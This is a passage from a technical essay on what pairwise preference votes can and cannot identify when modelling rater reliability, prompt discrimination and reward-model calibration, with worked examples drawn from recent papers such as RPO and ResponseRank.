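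Han and Kim also looked at individual battles in which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each chose a winner. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these battles, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share mistakes, but with only one vote per battle, it is impossible to tell whether the judges or the voter was wrong. If the judges were always right and voters chose the worse response 15.8% of the time, the rate would be the same.

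Having a second person vote on the same battles would help distinguish the two explanations. If the first voters had made random errors, second voters would agree with the judges in about 84% of the disputed battles. If the judges shared a mistake that voters rarely made, second voters would usually agree with the first voters. Han and Kim's results for whole pairings suggest that voter error accounts for much of the overlap, since the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion among the 23.

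## Which quantities the data can separate

A joint model assigns a value to every generator, prompt and rater, but some of these values may depend more on the analyst's conventions than on the votes. If two sets of values give every possible vote the same probability, no amount of data can show which set is right. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term "feasible set" for all the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well, and they judge an ambiguity by the worst loss it could cause in the intended use. To choose between two responses to the same prompt, a developer needs only their order, which may be the same throughout the feasible set, but that order is not enough to decide which raters are least reliable and should be dropped.

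### Shift, scale and sign

Without response deviations and covariates, the log-odds that generator i beats generator j are β_k a_x (θ_i − θ_j). Three kinds of change leave every such product as it was:

| Ambiguity | Change that no vote can reveal | Usual constraint | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Add c to every θ | Qualities average 0 | None, since zero is only a convention |
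| Scale | Multiply every θ by c and every a by d, and divide every β by cd | Discriminations average 1 and reliabilities average 1 | Other datasets are comparable only if their prompts and raters are equally good on average |
| Sign | Reverse the sign of every θ and every β | Every a is positive and the average β is positive | Raters who follow quality outweigh those who oppose it |

The scale constraint makes it hard to compare quality gaps across datasets. Suppose two crowds judge the same generators on the same prompts, and the second crowd is half as reliable. If each analysis sets its average reliability to 1, the estimated quality gaps will be half as large in the second. Including some raters in both crowds would reveal the difference in reliability.

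A majority of honest raters does not guarantee that the constraint on the average β selects the correct sign. If two raters have β = 1 and a third has β = −3, the average is negative, so the constraint selects the reversed solution, which treats the third rater as reliable and reverses the ranking. The same ambiguity produced am-ELO's reversed rankings. A few comparisons with known answers would determine the sign directly.

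Response deviations add a separate undetermined shift for every prompt, because adding a constant to all the deviations on one prompt does not change the predicted votes. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, remove this shift in their analysis of MENTAT, a dataset of decisions in mental healthcare. Eight clinicians rated the validity of five possible answers to each of 57 ambiguous questions. The researchers turned the ratings into pairwise preferences and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a slope for each clinician, which plays the role of β, and an offset. They required the five scores on each question to sum to zero. This fixes the shift but not the scale, since doubling every score and halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged. Fixing the scale requires a penalty or a second constraint.

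### Connecting raters and prompts

The constraints in the table are sufficient only if the votes link all the raters and prompts. Suppose two generators differ in quality by 1, rater A votes on prompts 1 and 2, and rater B votes on prompts 3 and 4. Each rater judges many pairs of responses per prompt. The last two columns give β × a under two explanations of the results.

| Rater | Prompt | Stronger generator's share | Raters differ | Prompts differ |
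|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 88% | 2 × 1 | 1 × 2 |
| A | 2 | 73% | 2 × 0.5 | 1 × 1 |
| B | 3 | 73% | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 |
| B | 4 | 62% | 1 × 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 |

The products are the same in every row, so both explanations fit perfectly. Either A is twice as reliable as B, or the raters are equally reliable and A happened to get more revealing prompts. The explanations make different predictions once the raters exchange prompts:

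| Rater | Prompt | Predicted share if raters differ | Predicted share if prompts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 88% | 73% |
| B | 1 | 73% | 88% |

We can draw a network with a point for each rater and each prompt, and a line wherever a rater voted on a prompt. If the quality gaps are known and a path connects every point to every other, the products determine all the reliabilities and discriminations up to one common factor. If the network splits into separate blocks, each block has its own unknown factor. Raters who share a prompt should also judge the same pairs of responses, so that differences in response quality are not mistaken for differences between raters.

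One shared prompt between two blocks is enough in principle to link them, but a long chain of blocks linked by few prompts gives poor estimates. If ten raters each share prompts only with the next, the comparison between the first and last combines the errors of nine links, so its standard error is three times that of a comparison between neighbours. Having every rater judge a common set of prompts avoids this. Random assignment can also help without deliberate overlap, because raters who each judge many random prompts should get prompts with similar discriminations on average. The separation then depends on the assignment procedure rather than on direct comparison.

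Comparisons must also link the generators. If raters compare one company's models only with each other and another company's models only with each other, the data cannot determine the gap between the two groups. If raters do compare models across the groups, each group must win at least one of those comparisons, or the estimated gap is infinite. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes a number of votes at least proportional to N log N.

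### One vote per prompt

A single vote cannot determine a prompt's discrimination, a, even if everything else is known. With a quality gap of 1 and a reliable rater, the stronger generator wins with probability σ(a). If it wins, the likelihood keeps rising as a grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. If it loses, the estimate is the smallest value the model allows.

Collecting many such prompts gives little information about how much discrimination varies between them. If half the prompts have discrimination a = 2 and half have a = 0.5, the stronger generator wins 75% of the votes at a quality gap of 1, just as it would if every prompt had a = 1.11. At a gap of 2, it wins 86% of the votes on the mixed prompts and 90% if every prompt has a = 1.11, but careless raters would also lower the win rate at large gaps in a similar way.

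Two votes per prompt are more informative than one, because the stronger generator tends to win both votes on a discriminating prompt. In this example the correlation between the two votes is only 0.09, so detecting it at two standard errors takes about 500 prompts. That would show that discrimination varies between prompts, but not which prompts discriminate most. Estimating one prompt's discrimination takes about as many votes as estimating one rater's reliability.

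With only two generators, a prompt's high discrimination also looks the same as a lasting strength of the better generator on that prompt. Votes on several generators help to tell the two apart, because discrimination multiplies all the quality gaps between generators by the same factor, while one generator's strength changes only the gaps that involve it.

### The mean and variance of one response

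Raters may split 60 to 40 because two responses are close in quality or because people disagree about what one of them is worth. A standard reward model represents both cases as a small score gap. A Gaussian reward model tries to separate them by giving each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s:

P(1 beats 2) = Φ((r_1 − r_2) / √(s_1² + s_2²)).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that votes cannot determine the shift or scale of this model. Adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number, leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

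The ambiguity is even larger in ordinary preference data. If each response appears in only one pair, a single win rate has to determine two means and two standard deviations. A win rate of 76% fits a gap of 1 between the means with both standard deviations equal to 1, but it also fits a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 1 and 2.65. A network reduces this ambiguity by giving similar responses similar estimates, but the estimates then depend on which responses count as similar in the network. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that variation in response length can affect a fitted scale even when preference strength and length-normalised reward differences stay the same. For this and other reasons, the paper does not interpret its scale as a measure of annotation noise.

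Fang and colleagues add two anchors. Each anchor is a threshold, and a label records whether the response's quality exceeds it, much as DualEval's correctness labels record success. Let q_1 and q_2 be the chances of exceeding the thresholds τ_1 and τ_2, with τ_1 < τ_2. Converting each chance to a position on the normal curve, z = Φ⁻¹(q), gives two equations, r − τ_1 = s z_1 and r − τ_2 = s z_2. Their solution is

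s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2) and r = τ_1 + s z_1.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, two responses might give these results:

| Response | Exceeds the low threshold | Exceeds the high threshold | Mean r | Standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

Votes between X and Y would split evenly, so they would not show that raters disagree more about Y. One threshold would not be enough either, because a 69% chance of exceeding −1 also fits a mean of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.

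### What the anchors achieved

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which several raters judged each pair. They produced the anchor labels automatically by scoring each response with an existing reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 judge and cutting the scores at a low and a high quantile. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two of the datasets, with anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

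| Training data | Method | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.665 |
| MultiPref | Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.680 |
| MultiPref | Gaussian, two anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.672 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley–Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.862 |
| HelpSteer3 | Gaussian, no anchors | 78.7% | 60.3% | 0.932 |
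| HelpSteer3 | Gaussian, two anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% | 0.742 |

The anchors raised RewardBench accuracy by 5 to 7 points over the Gaussian model without them. The benefit on human preferences was smaller. On MultiPref, plain Bradley–Terry remained slightly better on both measures. On HelpSteer3, the anchored model had the lowest log loss of the three, but its 0.742 was worse than the 0.693 obtained by giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

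Anchors weakened the strong correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations. Using half of the anchor labels gave almost the full benefit on RewardBench. Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several responses to 500 prompts and to train a small language model. They evaluated the results with another reward model, UltraRM-13b. The anchored models did best at picking responses and stayed stable during training, while the Gaussian model without anchors soon deteriorated.

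Choosing responses by a low quantile of their estimated quality worked better than choosing by a high one, so the estimated standard deviations evidently contained useful information. The quantile is r + Φ⁻¹(q)s, where r is the estimated mean and s is the estimated standard deviation. At the 25% quantile, a response with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 scores 1.16 and beats one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, which scores 0.65.

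The anchored models may not have measured human disagreement. The scores behind the anchor labels came from automatic judges, so variation around the thresholds partly reflects how well the network can predict those judges. The labels also gave the anchored models information about quality that the other models did not receive. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels would show how much of the gain came from separating mean and variance.

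### Hidden types of rater

Anonymous votes on a pair may split evenly for at least three reasons: everyone may be guessing, half the raters may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and the interface forces a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way votes determine only the average preference on a pair, not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many raters have no preference.

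More pairs do not necessarily help separate opposing tastes from random guessing. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives an example in which half the raters score responses by some weighting of their features and the other half use exactly the opposite weighting. If one group chooses a response with probability σ(d), the other chooses it with probability σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), so the average is 50% on every pair, as if everyone were guessing. Similarly, if only 40% of raters have tastes that cancel in this way, their votes look like those of an equal number of guessers.

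In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) recovered two simulated raters' preferences without knowing who cast each vote. One rater likes iced coffee, the other likes hot coffee, and each vote compares two temperatures. A standard model fitted to the pooled votes favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes. A model that assumed two raters with separate scores recovered both preferences.

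The two results rest on different assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of tastes, including perfectly opposed ones. The two types of coffee drinker are not perfectly opposed, because both prefer lukewarm coffee to coffee at either extreme. They also cast unequal shares of the votes (40% and 60%), and one type is more particular about temperature. The pooled votes therefore do not fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores, and a model limited to two types can recover both from the misfit.

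Dumoulin and colleagues had to tell the model how many types there were. The same method failed in a larger simulation, where the raters preferred short or long sentences. Liang's *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (2016) likewise separates errors from differing tastes by assuming only a few types.

### Asking raters for more than one vote

Asking raters to choose among three responses can distinguish opposed tastes from guessing. Suppose that half the raters score three responses at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half score them at −3, 0 and 3. Every two-way comparison splits evenly, as it would if the raters were guessing. In a three-way choice, the extreme responses get about 48% of the votes each and the middle one gets 5%, whereas guessers would give each a third.

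Chidambaram and colleagues apply an econometric theorem showing that one such choice per rater is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that scores are linear in known features, that the features vary enough, and that raters' tastes do not influence which responses they see. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* describes a related proof that two-way comparisons contain no information about correlations, while rankings of three alternatives do.

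Quantities that are identifiable in principle can still be estimated poorly. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. Three-way choices gave 58.4% accuracy for both opposites, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for two-way votes. Models trained with the true personality labels and more data reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

Another option is to keep two-way votes but record which ones came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of estimators, anonymous votes cannot reveal how much score differences vary between people, but pairs of votes by the same person can. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement on a single comparison by the covariance between a rater's two votes on it, coded as 1 and −1. This covariance equals twice the difference between how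 often two raters disagree and how often one rater reverses a vote.

Repeated votes by the same raters can distinguish opposing preferences from guessing. If half the raters choose response A 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time, two random raters disagree 50% of the time, but a rater who judges the same pair twice changes their vote only 18% of the time. With votes coded as +1 and −1, the covariance between a rater's two votes is 0.64. If all the raters guess, both rates are 50% and the covariance is 0. Adding a "no preference" option reveals the remaining quantity, the share of raters without a preference.

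Estimating these quantities for a single pair takes many votes. Saravanan and colleagues give a guarantee for deciding whether lasting disagreement and lack of preference are above chosen thresholds. If both quantities are at least 0.2 from their thresholds, 95% confidence requires about 15,300 ordinary votes, 3,800 repeated pairs of votes and 240 votes with a "no preference" option. In their simulations, 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough. Few datasets have even that many votes per pair, so an analyst would have to pool similar pairs.

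### Comparing responses to different prompts

Votes between responses to the same prompt cannot determine that prompt's baseline. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that in DPO the baseline depends only on the prompt and drops out of the loss.

If a rater instead compares a response to prompt 1 with a response to prompt 2, the log-odds for a rater of reliability 1 are

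(s_1 − b_1) − (s_2 − b_2),

where s is a response's score on a prompt of average difficulty and b is the prompt's difficulty. The difference b_1 − b_2 now affects the vote. Enough comparisons of this kind, linking all the prompts, determine every baseline apart from one common constant. The baseline may not be pure difficulty, however. A rater who thinks a mediocre proof is worth more than a good limerick may simply care more about mathematics.

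Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts because these usually differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, so raters choose the better one more often. If one generator's responses to a prompt have normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, a rater's accuracy depends only on the product of s and the rater's reliability β. Accuracy is 67.5% when the product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. A rise from the first figure to the second could mean that the raters became twice as reliable or that the responses became twice as varied, which is the scale ambiguity again.

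If the quality of responses to each prompt has variance 1 and the prompts' average quality has variance 3, comparing responses across prompts raises a rater's accuracy from 67.5% to 77.8%. The gain would disappear if the comparison were so unnatural that it halved the rater's reliability.

In experiments with six language models and two datasets, Sun and colleagues found that cross-prompt comparisons produced reward models that were better at picking the best of 500 responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and the comparisons did no clear harm when quality varied widely. But all the preference labels came from existing reward models, which can score any two responses on a common scale whether or not their baselines are meaningful. The experiments did not test whether people can make cross-prompt comparisons reliably.

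### Priors for sparse data

A prior makes every parameter estimable, including those that the votes do not determine. In the example with raters A and B on separate prompts, suppose the logarithms of all the reliabilities and discriminations have the same normal prior, centred on zero. The estimated reliability of A is then 1.59 times that of B, which lies between the ratios of 1 and 2 in the two explanations. Doubling the prior's standard deviation for raters, but not for prompts, raises the ratio to 1.85. More votes on the same prompts would not change either estimate.

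Refitting the model with a different prior is a useful check on how much an estimate depends on the prior. If the estimate moves substantially, the data may only be sparse, in which case the prior's influence fades as votes accumulate. If more data of the same kind would not stop the estimate from moving, it is determined by the prior rather than the data. With one vote per prompt, it is usually safest to give all prompts the same discrimination or to predict each prompt's discrimination from its text.

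### Held-out tests

A random sample of withheld votes cannot resolve an ambiguity, because equivalent sets of values give the same predictions for those votes. In the example, withheld votes from A on prompt 1 would favour neither explanation, but votes from B on prompt 1 would distinguish them. If B is half as reliable as A, the correct explanation has an average log loss of 0.582 on B's votes, compared with 0.665 for the other. The analyst should therefore test the model on votes from combinations of rater and prompt that were not used to fit it.

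Withholding every vote by some raters tests whether the model works for new people. The analyst can estimate each withheld rater's β from some of their votes, then predict the remaining votes twice, once with that β and once with an average reliability. If the rater's own β predicts no better than the average, individual reliabilities are not worth estimating from that amount of data. Withholding whole prompts tests whether the model can predict a prompt's discrimination from its text.

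A leaderboard needs some votes on a withheld generator to estimate the generator's quality, θ, before it can predict the rest. A reward model can score the generator's responses without any votes, so it should be given the harder test of predicting all of them.

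## Training a reward model on adjusted votes, and its calibration

Held-out votes show whether a reward model picks the responses that raters prefer and whether its probabilities are calibrated. Responses that the model gives a 70% chance of winning should win about 70% of their votes. A joint model should help with calibration because it accounts for the raters and prompts that make votes more or less one-sided, but the right probability depends on whose vote the reward model should predict.

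### Measuring the quality of a probability

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed win rates across groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size.

The Brier score and log loss grade each prediction separately. Let p be the predicted chance that a response wins, and let y be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)². Log loss is the average of −log p for responses that win and −log(1 − p) for responses that lose. Lower values are better on all three measures. Suppose that the better response in every pair wins 70% of the votes:

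| Prediction for the better response | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.765 |

A model that predicts a 50% chance of winning for every response has no calibration error, because half of all responses win, but it is useless for choosing between them. The Brier score and log loss are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true chance of winning, so a model does better on them both by being calibrated and by telling likely winners from likely losers.

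Preference files usually list the winner first, which can distort measurements of calibration. If the analyst reads the pairs only in that order, the first response always wins, and a well-calibrated prediction of 70% looks 30 points too low. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, therefore counts every pair in both orders.

Small groups also inflate the measured calibration error. With 100 votes in a group and a true win rate of 70%, chance alone moves the observed win rate by 3.7 percentage points on average. A calibration error of 0.03 on a small test set may therefore be due to chance alone.

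Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 30% under two different weather patterns. If it rains on 20% of those days under one pattern and 40% under the other, the forecast is calibrated overall but wrong under both. A reward model can likewise be calibrated across all raters but wrong for careful and careless raters separately.

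### Whose vote should the prediction match?

A prediction can refer to the next vote by a randomly chosen rater or a named rater, or to the vote of an ideal rater who is reliable and unbiased. Suppose that half the raters have reliability β = 2 and the other half vote at random. When the better response leads by 1, the reliable raters choose it 88% of the time and the others 50%, so it wins 69% of the pooled votes. When it leads by 3, the reliable raters almost always choose it, but it wins only about 75% of the pooled votes, and a larger lead can't raise its share above 75%.

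Plain Bradley–Terry cannot fit both figures. Multiplying the quality gap by 0.80 matches the 69% at a gap of 1 but predicts 92% instead of 75% at a gap of 3. A multiplier of 0.36 matches the 75% but predicts 59% at a gap of 1. With equal numbers of votes at the two gaps, the best multiplier is 0.42, and both predictions are wrong.

A neural network can't always avoid the problem by spacing its scores differently, because score gaps add up. Suppose response A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1 and C leads D by 1. Scores that correctly predict 69% for each step predict 92% for A against D, when the true figure is 75%. The network has more freedom if each response appears in only one pair, but it then has to predict from the text which pairs have large gaps.

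The table compares four ways of predicting the votes in this example. The last column averages over equal numbers of votes at the two gaps.

| Prediction | At a gap of 1 | At a gap of 3 | Log loss on the actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 60% | 78% | 0.601 |
| Average over all raters | 69% | 75% | 0.591 |
| Reliable rater's probability, used for every vote | 88% | 99.8% | 1.128 |
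| Each named rater's own probability | 88% or 50% | 99.8% or 50% | 0.442 |

Adjusting for noise can make predictions of ordinary votes much worse. If a developer removes the raters who vote at random and trains only on the reliable ones, the log loss (third row) is far above the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every vote. The quality scores are correct, but the predictions ignore the random voters, who will cast half the votes. To predict the vote of a randomly chosen rater, the developer has to average σ(β_k Δ) over all the raters, where Δ is the quality gap.

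In this example, pooling raises the log loss by only about 0.01 when predicting the votes of randomly chosen raters. Knowing who is voting lowers it by much more, about 0.15. A joint model is therefore most useful when the same raters will vote again, or when the developer wants the quality scores themselves.

The ideal rater is the hardest target to test, because nobody observes that rater's votes. Defining the target also requires a convention for how reliable the ideal rater is. At a gap of 1, a rater with β = 1 chooses the better response 73% of the time, one with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time, and one who never errs always chooses it. Correctness labels can test the definition in which the rater never errs, but only on questions with definite answers.

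### From latent estimates to a reward model

A developer can fit the latent model first and use it to label the pairs. Each pair gets a soft label t, the latent model's probability that the first response is better. The reward model, whose own probability is p, then minimises

−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

In the earlier example of two generators whose average qualities differed by 1, a single vote moved the estimated gap between their responses to 1.9 or −0.6. The stronger generator's response would then get a soft label of about 87% after a win and 35% after a loss, instead of 100% and 0%, so a careless vote does less damage. But the labels also reflect each generator's average quality, because the stronger generator's response would get 73% before any vote. The reward model can then match the labels partly by recognising which generator wrote the text. This risk is smaller when several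 raters judge each pair, because their votes outweigh the generators' averages.

Another option is to put the rater and prompt terms inside the loss. The reward model still computes a score r(x, y), but training explains each vote with the log-odds

β_k a_x [r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)] + w·z.

The developer fits the reliabilities, discriminations and covariate weights together with the network, then keeps only r. When two responses have equal scores, a vote by a rater with β = 1 contributes a gradient of 0.5 to the difference between their scores, and a vote by a rater with β = 0.3 contributes 0.15. Because this approach uses the text from the start, it does not have to estimate a response's quality from one vote. It still needs constraints to fix the scale of β, a and r. Unlike a small latent model, a large network can memorise its training votes, including those of a rater who votes at random,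 and that rater will then look reliable. Estimating β on votes that the network has not trained on avoids this.

The simplest method is to weight each vote by its rater's estimated reliability and leave the loss otherwise unchanged. This reduces the influence of poor raters but doesn't correct the size of the gap their votes imply. Suppose a response leads by 2. A rater with β = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time. Weighting their votes 1 to 0.25, as the slope model does for close pairs, gives a combined share of 85% and an estimated gap of 1.74. Putting β inside the loss would recover the gap of 2.

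### Robust Preference Optimization

*Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines weighting with soft labels. Its method, RPO, uses the same rater model as Crowd-BT, in which rater k follows a collective preference with probability q_k and reverses it otherwise. RPO gets the preference probabilities from a language model instead of fitting a separate score for every item. The paper applies RPO to DPO and three related algorithms, which train the language model directly. In DPO, a response's implicit score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model.

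Training starts with every q_k at 0.9 and repeats these steps for each batch of votes:

1. For each vote, compute p, the language model's current probability that the collective preference agrees with the vote.
2. Compute the probability that the vote is correct, w = p q_k / (p q_k + (1 − p)(1 − q_k)).
3. Update the language model to reduce −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p), with w held fixed.
4. Move each rater's q_k a tenth of the way towards the average w of that rater's votes in the batch.

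The table shows the effect on a single vote when q_k is 0.9. The pull is how strongly the vote widens the score gap in favour of the chosen response.

| Model's probability for the vote, p | Probability that the vote is correct, w | Pull in plain DPO, 1 − p | Pull in RPO, w − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
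| 1% | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The most surprising votes have the most influence in plain DPO, whereas in RPO a vote to which the model assigns almost no probability has hardly any. As long as q_k is above one half, w is larger than p, so every vote still moves the model towards the response that the rater chose. Cao and colleagues describe the loss as reversing the direction of training when w is near zero, but under this condition it only weakens the vote's influence.

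Cao and colleagues trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on responses to prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each cell gives the win rate without RPO, then with it.

| Algorithm | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
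|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 → 35.5 | 12.4 → 14.7 | 40.8 → 44.1 | 23.4 → 28.8 |
| IPO | 30.8 → 32.9 | 11.5 → 12.0 | 43.6 → 48.3 | 27.0 → 29.0 |
| SimPO | 28.3 → 30.4 | 13.6 → 15.6 | 44.5 → 46.9 | 20.8 → 23.1 |
| CPO | 26.3 → 27.6 | 13.5 → 14.7 | 35.9 → 40.1 | 25.7 → 28.3 |

RPO improved every figure, but the largest gain depends on its settings. With DPO on Mistral, starting q at 0.9 raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate 7 points above plain DPO. Starting it at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave a win rate of about 31%, a gain of 2 to 3 points. On Arena-Hard, those three values gave 11.8% to 12.4%, no better than plain DPO. The main results use the settings that did best overall on the same two benchmarks.

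These results also do not show that modelling individual raters helps, because the training data do not identify the raters. Cao and colleagues treated all the votes as coming from one virtual rater, which is a sensible simplification for predicting pooled votes. In the example with random voters, the reliable half has q = 1 and the random half has q = 0.5, so a single rater with q = 0.75 and the reliable raters' slope reproduces both the 69% and the 75% exactly. However, we cannot use a single-rater model to tell which raters are reliable.

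Cao and colleagues tested the reliability estimates by giving two simulated raters copies of UltraFeedback and reversing a growing share of one rater's labels. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, RPO's estimates stayed close to reference values based on GPT-4o's labels, and the estimate for the unaltered rater remained stable. RPO assumes this kind of error, so the test does not cover raters who err mainly on close pairs or who share a bias.

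They also prove that repeated updates converge to a rater's true reliability from any starting point between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the language model already gives the true probability of each collective preference and that these probabilities are not all 50%. In practice the model has to learn them from the same votes. If a response wins 69% of its votes, the collective preference could favour it with probability 69% if q = 1, 74% if q = 0.9, or 88% if q = 0.75. Only the pattern across many pairs can distinguish these explanations, which may be why the starting value matters so much after a single pass through the data. Cao and colleagues measured win rates but not calibration.

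### Calibration on benchmarks

*RewardUQ* gives some idea of how well calibrated ordinary reward models are. It reports results for models trained on three preference datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each, and tested on RewardBench. The models started from either Qwen3 language models or Skywork reward models, which already had extensive preference training.

Each method predicts a score and a margin of uncertainty around it. One trains 20 small output layers and uses the spread of their scores as the margin. The others train several sets of adapter weights, switch off random parts of one model, or calculate the uncertainty of a single linear output layer. The margins on two responses' scores give bounds on the probability that one beats the other. If one response leads by 1 and each score has a margin of 0.5, the true gap could be from 0 to 2 and the win probability from 50%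 to 88%. This uncertainty comes from limited training data and would shrink with more votes, but the randomness of the votes themselves would remain.

The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10, and no method was best throughout. Starting from a model with preference training mattered more than which method was used. Most of the smaller models' predictions were near 50%, and the few confident ones were slightly overconfident.

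An error just under 0.10 is large enough to matter, given that plain Bradley–Terry has an error of only 0.06 in the example with random voters. The two figures also measure different things, because RewardBench accepts only one answer per pair. A model that correctly predicts that 75% of raters will choose a clearly better response therefore looks underconfident on RewardBench. Tuning the probabilities to the benchmark would make them better at predicting an ideal rater's choices but worse at predicting the next human vote.

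Thies and colleagues studied the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each question has four responses, of which one is correct. They turned the scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options:

P(response i is best) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)).

Their appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, presumably as shorthand, since reward scores can be negative. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the first response a 61% chance. They pooled these probabilities over all questions and positions, sorted them into ten groups, and compared the probabilities in each group with the share of its responses that were correct.

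Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies gradually in the first two categories, while one small slip can make a maths answer wrong. A reward model may then confidently give a high score to a nearly correct solution that is in fact wrong.

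The calibration errors were computed from the models' raw scores. If two models ranked every response identically and one gave scores twice as large, they would have the same accuracy but different calibration errors. Some of the variation in calibration error between models could therefore come from the scale of their scores, which a developer could correct in minutes.

In another experiment, they predicted how people rank films and political parties. A method that trained a separate classifier for each pair of items was well calibrated on pairs, but calibration became poor when they converted its probabilities into a single set of Plackett–Luce scores. Reward models face the same restriction, since all their predictions have to come from differences between scores.

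### Adding labels of absolute quality

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The chance that A beats B is the chance that A's rating is higher. The next training stage anchors the ratings with labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which push them into the ranges 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9.

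On RewardBench, the calibration error was 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% after preference training and 5.2% with the quality labels. These figures measure calibration on the three quality levels, not on votes, and a model trained on those levels should be better at predicting them. The comparison does not include a Bradley–Terry model. The labels lowered the same model's accuracy on RewardBench pairs from 91.3% to 88.9%, although accuracy on human preferences in the PPE benchmark rose from 63.9% to 64.6%.

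The model's pairwise probabilities also need an adjustment before they can predict votes. If two responses are each equally likely to get 7, 8 or 9, each has a one-third chance of being rated higher, and there is a one-third chance that they tie. Splitting ties evenly would give each response the expected 50%.

### Inferring the strength of a preference

A vote shows which response a rater preferred but not by how much. The size of the quality gap matters when a generator's output is unpredictable. Suppose a cautious answer has quality 1, while a risky approach yields quality 2 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. The risky approach averages 0.8, so the cautious answer is better. If the reward model compresses the −10 to −3, the risky average rises to 1.5 and the risky approach wrongly appears better. Training on pooled votes encourages this compression, because random voters keep even the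 clearest preferences from looking one-sided.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the circumstances of a vote, such as response time, as evidence of how strong the preference is. People tend to decide faster when the choice is easy. But some people are faster than others, so ResponseRank compares times only within groups of similar votes, such as those by one rater. It ranks the votes in each group from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial item with a score of 0 at the bottom. The reward model learns score gaps that make this ranking probable under the Plackett–Luce model.

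Take a group of two votes in which the chosen responses lead by 1.7 and 0.5. The ranking with the larger gap first has probability

[exp(1.7) / (exp(1.7) + exp(0.5) + 1)] × [exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + 1)] = 0.42.

The first factor is the probability that the larger gap ranks ahead of both other items, and the second is the probability that the smaller gap ranks ahead of the artificial item. If the rater had taken longer over the first vote, the required order would be reversed and its probability would be 0.17. Training would then bring the two gaps closer or reverse their order. In a group with one vote, the formula becomes exp(r) / (exp(r) + 1) = σ(r), where r is the score gap, so the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

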